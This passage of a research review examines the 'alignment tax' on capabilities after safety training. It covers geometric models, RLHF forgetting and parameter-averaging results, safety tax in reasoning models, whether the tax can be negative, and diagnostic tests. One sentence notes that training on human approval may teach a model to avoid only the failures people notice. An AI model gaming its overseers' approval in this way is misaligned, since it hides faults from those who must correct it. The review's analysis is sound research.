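where $d$ is the number of dimensions in the model's activations. The fixed part, $\tau_0$, comes from capabilities that overlap with safety because of the structure of the data. The remainder, $R(d)$, arises because a model has to fit many unrelated features into a limited space, so some of them overlap by accident. If $m'$ capabilities overlap with safety only by accident and their directions are random, $R(d)$ is roughly $m'/d$. With 100 such capabilities, it falls from 0.1 at 1,000 dimensions to 0.01 at 10,000. If larger models also have proportionally more capabilities to protect, it doesn't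 fall at all.

Young expects the alignment tax on arithmetic and translation to shrink as models grow, and the tax on persuasive writing and chemistry to level off above zero. Persuading and manipulating people both require a good understanding of what they believe, and the same knowledge of chemistry can help someone make a medicine or a poison.

The paper doesn't test these predictions. One is that each capability will fall in proportion to its tax rate, which researchers could measure before training. This prediction assumes that every overlap is a conflict, and it doesn't follow from Young's geometry. A step straight towards safety changes a capability in proportion to the cosine, not its square. A cosine of −0.3 should therefore reduce the capability three times as much as one of −0.1, not nine times.

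Another prediction is that holding a capability fixed can ease a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness if the capability overlaps positively with one and negatively with the other. Fixing a capability only removes options, though, so it can't make a better pair of gains possible. Suppose the cosine between helpfulness and harmlessness is −0.2, and a reasoning capability has a cosine of 0.5 with helpfulness and −0.5 with harmlessness. The largest equal gain in both is $0.63B$. When reasoning is fixed, Young's formula gives 0.73, but that figure is a share of a smaller maximum. In the original units, the gain is still $0.63B$. Fixing a capability could still help an imperfect training method avoid a bad step.

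Young acknowledges that the theory holds only for small changes and takes the safety direction as given. The second assumption limits what we can conclude from $\tau_0$ about inherent conflict. If the measured safety direction responds to any mention of chemicals, it will overlap with chemistry in models of every size because the measure of safety is crude, even if the two don't inherently conflict.

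### Lost capabilities that developers recovered

Experiments on capability loss give more direct evidence of how much is avoidable, though they do not measure the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. Ouyang and colleagues found that training GPT-3 with PPO lowered its scores on two reading-comprehension tests (SQuAD and DROP), a test of choosing sensible endings (HellaSwag), and French-to-English translation. They then added a term to the training objective that rewarded the model for predicting pretraining text.

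The extra term reduced the performance losses on every test and raised HellaSwag above GPT-3's score. Labellers liked the new model about as much as the old one. GPT-3 still scored higher on DROP, translation and a second version of SQuAD. Increasing the KL penalty worked much worse, because it reduced the reward substantially and never fully restored performance on SQuAD or DROP. Much of the original loss therefore came from the training method, since a different method kept nearly the same benefits with smaller losses.

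Lin and colleagues looked for ways to prevent forgetting with fewer drawbacks. As they trained OpenLLaMA-3B on human preferences, its reward rose while its translation and reading comprehension scores kept falling. Its scores on common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined. Early stopping, penalties on parameter changes and several other methods reduced the forgetting, but they also reduced the reward. Averaging the model's parameters from before and after preference training gave the best trade-off between reward and forgetting.

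Lin and colleagues also tried mixing in pretraining data, as Ouyang and colleagues had. Even with up to four times as much pretraining data as preference data, this method did worse than averaging on two of three benchmarks. They suspect their sample was too small to preserve everything the model had learned, since it covered only about 0.01% of the pretraining data.

They then let the averaging shares differ between the lower, middle and upper layers of the network. They applied this to two published models that other developers had trained with DPO:

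| Model | Win rate against GPT-4 | Reading | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.10% | 37.47 | 66.34 | 36.55 |
| With averaging | 9.32% | 38.93 | 66.55 | 37.23 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3% | 41.15 | 66.3 | 38.09 |
| With averaging | 11.5% | 42.45 | 66.4 | 38.71 |

Every score rose, so neither original model was on the Pareto front for these tests. Some of the gains are tiny and could be due to chance, but together they make it unlikely that the loss was entirely unavoidable. Lin and colleagues note that their method did not remove all of the loss.

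### Safety training for reasoning models

Results from reasoning models look worse at first. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, a model that had already learned to write long reasoning traces, to refuse harmful questions. They compared two training sets of 1,000 examples each. In DirectRefusal, every refusal follows the same short piece of reasoning, while in SafeChain the model reasons at length before refusing. The reasoning score below averages two maths tests and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

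| Model | Reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than before its reasoning training. Huang and colleagues concluded that a trade-off seems unavoidable when developers train for reasoning first and safety second. They called the loss of reasoning ability the *safety tax*.

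Their results for three models make "unavoidable" look too strong. The table shows the changes in percentage points after safety training:

| Starting model | DirectRefusal: GPQA | DirectRefusal: harmful answers | SafeChain: GPQA | SafeChain: harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | −23.2 | −59.6 | −7.1 | −29.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | −15.2 | −44.4 | −1.0 | −8.6 |
| LIMO-32B | −14.6 | −28.3 | −8.1 | +1.0 |

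After training on SafeChain, LIMO-32B lost 8 points of reasoning and became no safer. The DeepSeek model lost only 1 point. SafeChain's examples came from a related DeepSeek model, and Huang and colleagues suspect that examples similar to a model's own outputs do less damage. But SafeChain also improved the DeepSeek model's safety less than DirectRefusal did. For each point of reduction in harmful answers, the model lost 0.34 points on GPQA with DirectRefusal and 0.12 with SafeChain. The choice of examples therefore changed the GPQA loss per point of safety by a factor of about three, although the SafeChain figure rests on a very small change in the GPQA score.

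The experiment also lacks a control to show whether the safety content caused the loss. A thousand examples with identical, very short reasoning might teach a model to stop reasoning, whatever their topic. Training the model on harmless questions in the same format would test this.

Its measure of harm is also questionable. One of the "harmful" questions asks for the F-word in Spanish, which many people would expect a chatbot to answer. The study's main results include only reasoning tests, although Young describes it as showing that safety training damages reasoning more than other abilities.

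Some later researchers treat the loss as avoidable. Young reports that a method by Niu and colleagues, which removes the part of each safety update that would affect general capabilities, reduced performance by less than 1% on most benchmarks and by at most 2.67% on maths and programming. According to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), another method freezes the parameters that matter most for reasoning, and one study found that safety examples with shorter reasoning gave a better trade-off. If so, DirectRefusal's reasoning may have done more damage by being uniform than by being short.

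*SAVeR²* (2026) describes a method meant to improve safety without reducing general capability. The method first teaches a model to reason about safety with worked examples, then trains it with GRPO on prompts of moderate difficulty, using several rewards that a program can check. The paper defines the safety tax as any fall in reasoning performance after safety training, and says that this definition attributes the fall directly to the safety training. A before-and-after comparison alone can't show that safety training in particular caused the fall, because further training on almost anything can cause forgetting.

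*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause. This definition assumes that the cost is inherent without showing it. The survey's observation that the methods tested so far have left a slight loss is better supported.

### Can the tax be negative?

Some safety researchers argue that alignment training can make a model *more* capable, which would make the tax negative. Preference training turned models that only continued text into assistants that millions of people use. Labellers in Ouyang et al.'s study preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Leike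 proposed measuring the tax as the extra computing power needed to match an unaligned model, and by that measure the tax here was well below zero.

A negative tax would also change companies' incentives. Ouyang and colleagues worried that developers might not adopt alignment methods that make models less capable. A method that improves both safety and capability would appeal even to a company that cares only about capability.

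The main objection is that GPT-3 is the wrong comparison. A company with no interest in safety could run the same training and tell labellers to reward helpfulness alone. The performance lost to harmlessness is the difference between that model and one trained for both. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first in training, so their results are little help in estimating this difference. Their headline measure also favours the conclusion, because labellers judged how well a model followed instructions, which it had been trained to do.

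Critics add that alignment spending can have a cost even when it improves capability, if the same money would have improved capability more elsewhere. A technique that helps today's models may do nothing to make a safe advanced AI easier to build than a dangerous one. And training on human approval may teach a model to avoid only the failures that people notice. Defenders accept that preference training has such flaws but expect researchers to find better techniques in which safety itself makes the system more competent.

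The evidence supports a negative tax, meaning a gain in capability, for preference training as a whole, but not for its harmlessness component. Young's geometry allows for either a gain or a loss. A full step towards safety raises capability if the cosine between the safety and capability directions is +0.3, and lowers it if the cosine is −0.3. The sign has to be measured for each pair of qualities.

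### When the weights change after training

A developer can also lose something when a model is trained with one set of weights and later used under another. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) considers this case, which can arise when customers need different balances or a regulator tightens the rules.

Gans assumes that each prompt has a limited number of possible replies, each with a score on every objective. Training uses one set of weights on the objectives and a KL penalty. When the model is used, the weights are sometimes different, which makes a different reply the best. Gans compares the trained model with an idealised system that keeps the starting model, learns the current weights and always picks the best reply. Under Gans's theorem, this system scores higher on average whenever $\beta$, the strength of the penalty, is small enough.

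The painkiller replies show why. Suppose the starting model gives the full answer, the answer with a warning and the refusal equally often. Training uses weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, which favour the full answer. The developer then changes the weights to 0.4 and 0.6, which favour the answer with a warning. These are the average scores under the new weights:

| System | Score |
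|---|---|
| Best reply chosen under the new weights | 7.00 |
| Starting model | 6.40 |
| Trained model, $\beta=1$ | 6.37 |
| Trained model, $\beta=0.1$ | 6.01 |

With $\beta=0.1$, the trained model gives the full answer more than 99% of the time. Under the new weights, it does worse than a model with no preference training, because it has almost stopped giving the reply the developer now wants.

The inequality in the theorem is less informative than it looks. Training with a KL penalty always leaves some probability on worse replies, so perfect selection would do better at any value of $\beta$, even if the weights never changed. More importantly, as $\beta$ shrinks, the gap closes if the weights stay the same but grows towards a full point if they change as in the example.

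A real system can't consider every reply, either. If the starting model gives the best reply 1% of the time, eight samples have an 8% chance of including it. Gans accepts that training on fixed weights can be better when selecting among replies is too slow or expensive, and proves that this training never lowers the expected result if the objective stays the same and the reward measures it correctly. If the weights might change, Gans recommends a larger $\beta$.

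The loss that Gans calls a "capability tax" doesn't necessarily mean the model has forgotten anything. The loss occurs only when the objectives conflict and the weights are wrong. If one reply were best on every objective, changing the weights would make no difference.

### How to tell the causes apart

When one objective declines, the cause may be a real conflict, the wrong weights, poor measurement or faulty optimisation. Each predicts a different result when the developer changes one thing and keeps the rest the same:

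| Possible cause | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty optimisation | Keep the reward and change the training method | The total reward rises, and the lost objective recovers without a loss elsewhere |
| Poor measurement | Have careful judges score the same replies without seeing the training scores | The training scores rise while the judges' scores fall |
| Wrong weights | Keep the scores and retrain with different weights | One objective improves, another declines, and the developer prefers the new balance |
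| Real conflict | Ask experts to write better replies, and repeat the training on larger models | Nobody finds a reply that improves one objective without worsening the other |

If a chatbot keeps giving the vague painkiller reply, the developer can first check whether the reward model scores the answer with a warning higher. If it does, either training has failed to find that answer or the KL penalty is keeping the chatbot too close to its original behavior. If the reward model scores the vague reply higher, its scores are wrong, because the answer with a warning is better on both objectives.

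If the chatbot gives the full answer when the developer would prefer the warning, the reward weights are wrong. Changing them lowers helpfulness by 2 points and raises harmlessness by 3. The loss of helpfulness reflects a real conflict between the two objectives unless someone can write a reply that scores 9 for helpfulness and 7 for harmlessness.

Some existing experiments come close to these tests. Lin and colleagues' averaging changed the model but not the reward, and it improved every score, which suggests faulty optimisation. Song and colleagues' summaries improved on all three qualities when the judge checked individual sentences and facts, which points to poor measurement. Dai and colleagues partly tested whether the weights were wrong by comparing Safe RLHF with several fixed weights.

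Young suggests testing for a real conflict by plotting the loss on each task against model size. A loss that shrinks towards zero would suggest that small models lack room for both qualities, while one that levels off would suggest a lasting conflict. The conflict in Bai and colleagues' reward models shrank as the models grew, which fits the first pattern so far, but their results can't show whether the loss would reach zero in a larger model. Even a loss that levels off wouldn't prove a real conflict, because models of every size may have learned from the same flawed labels.

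A single better reply is enough to disprove a conflict on a given prompt. Failing to find one is weaker evidence that the conflict exists, and its strength depends on who searched. For example, a pharmacist might write a safe and complete answer about painkillers that neither the labellers nor the model had produced.
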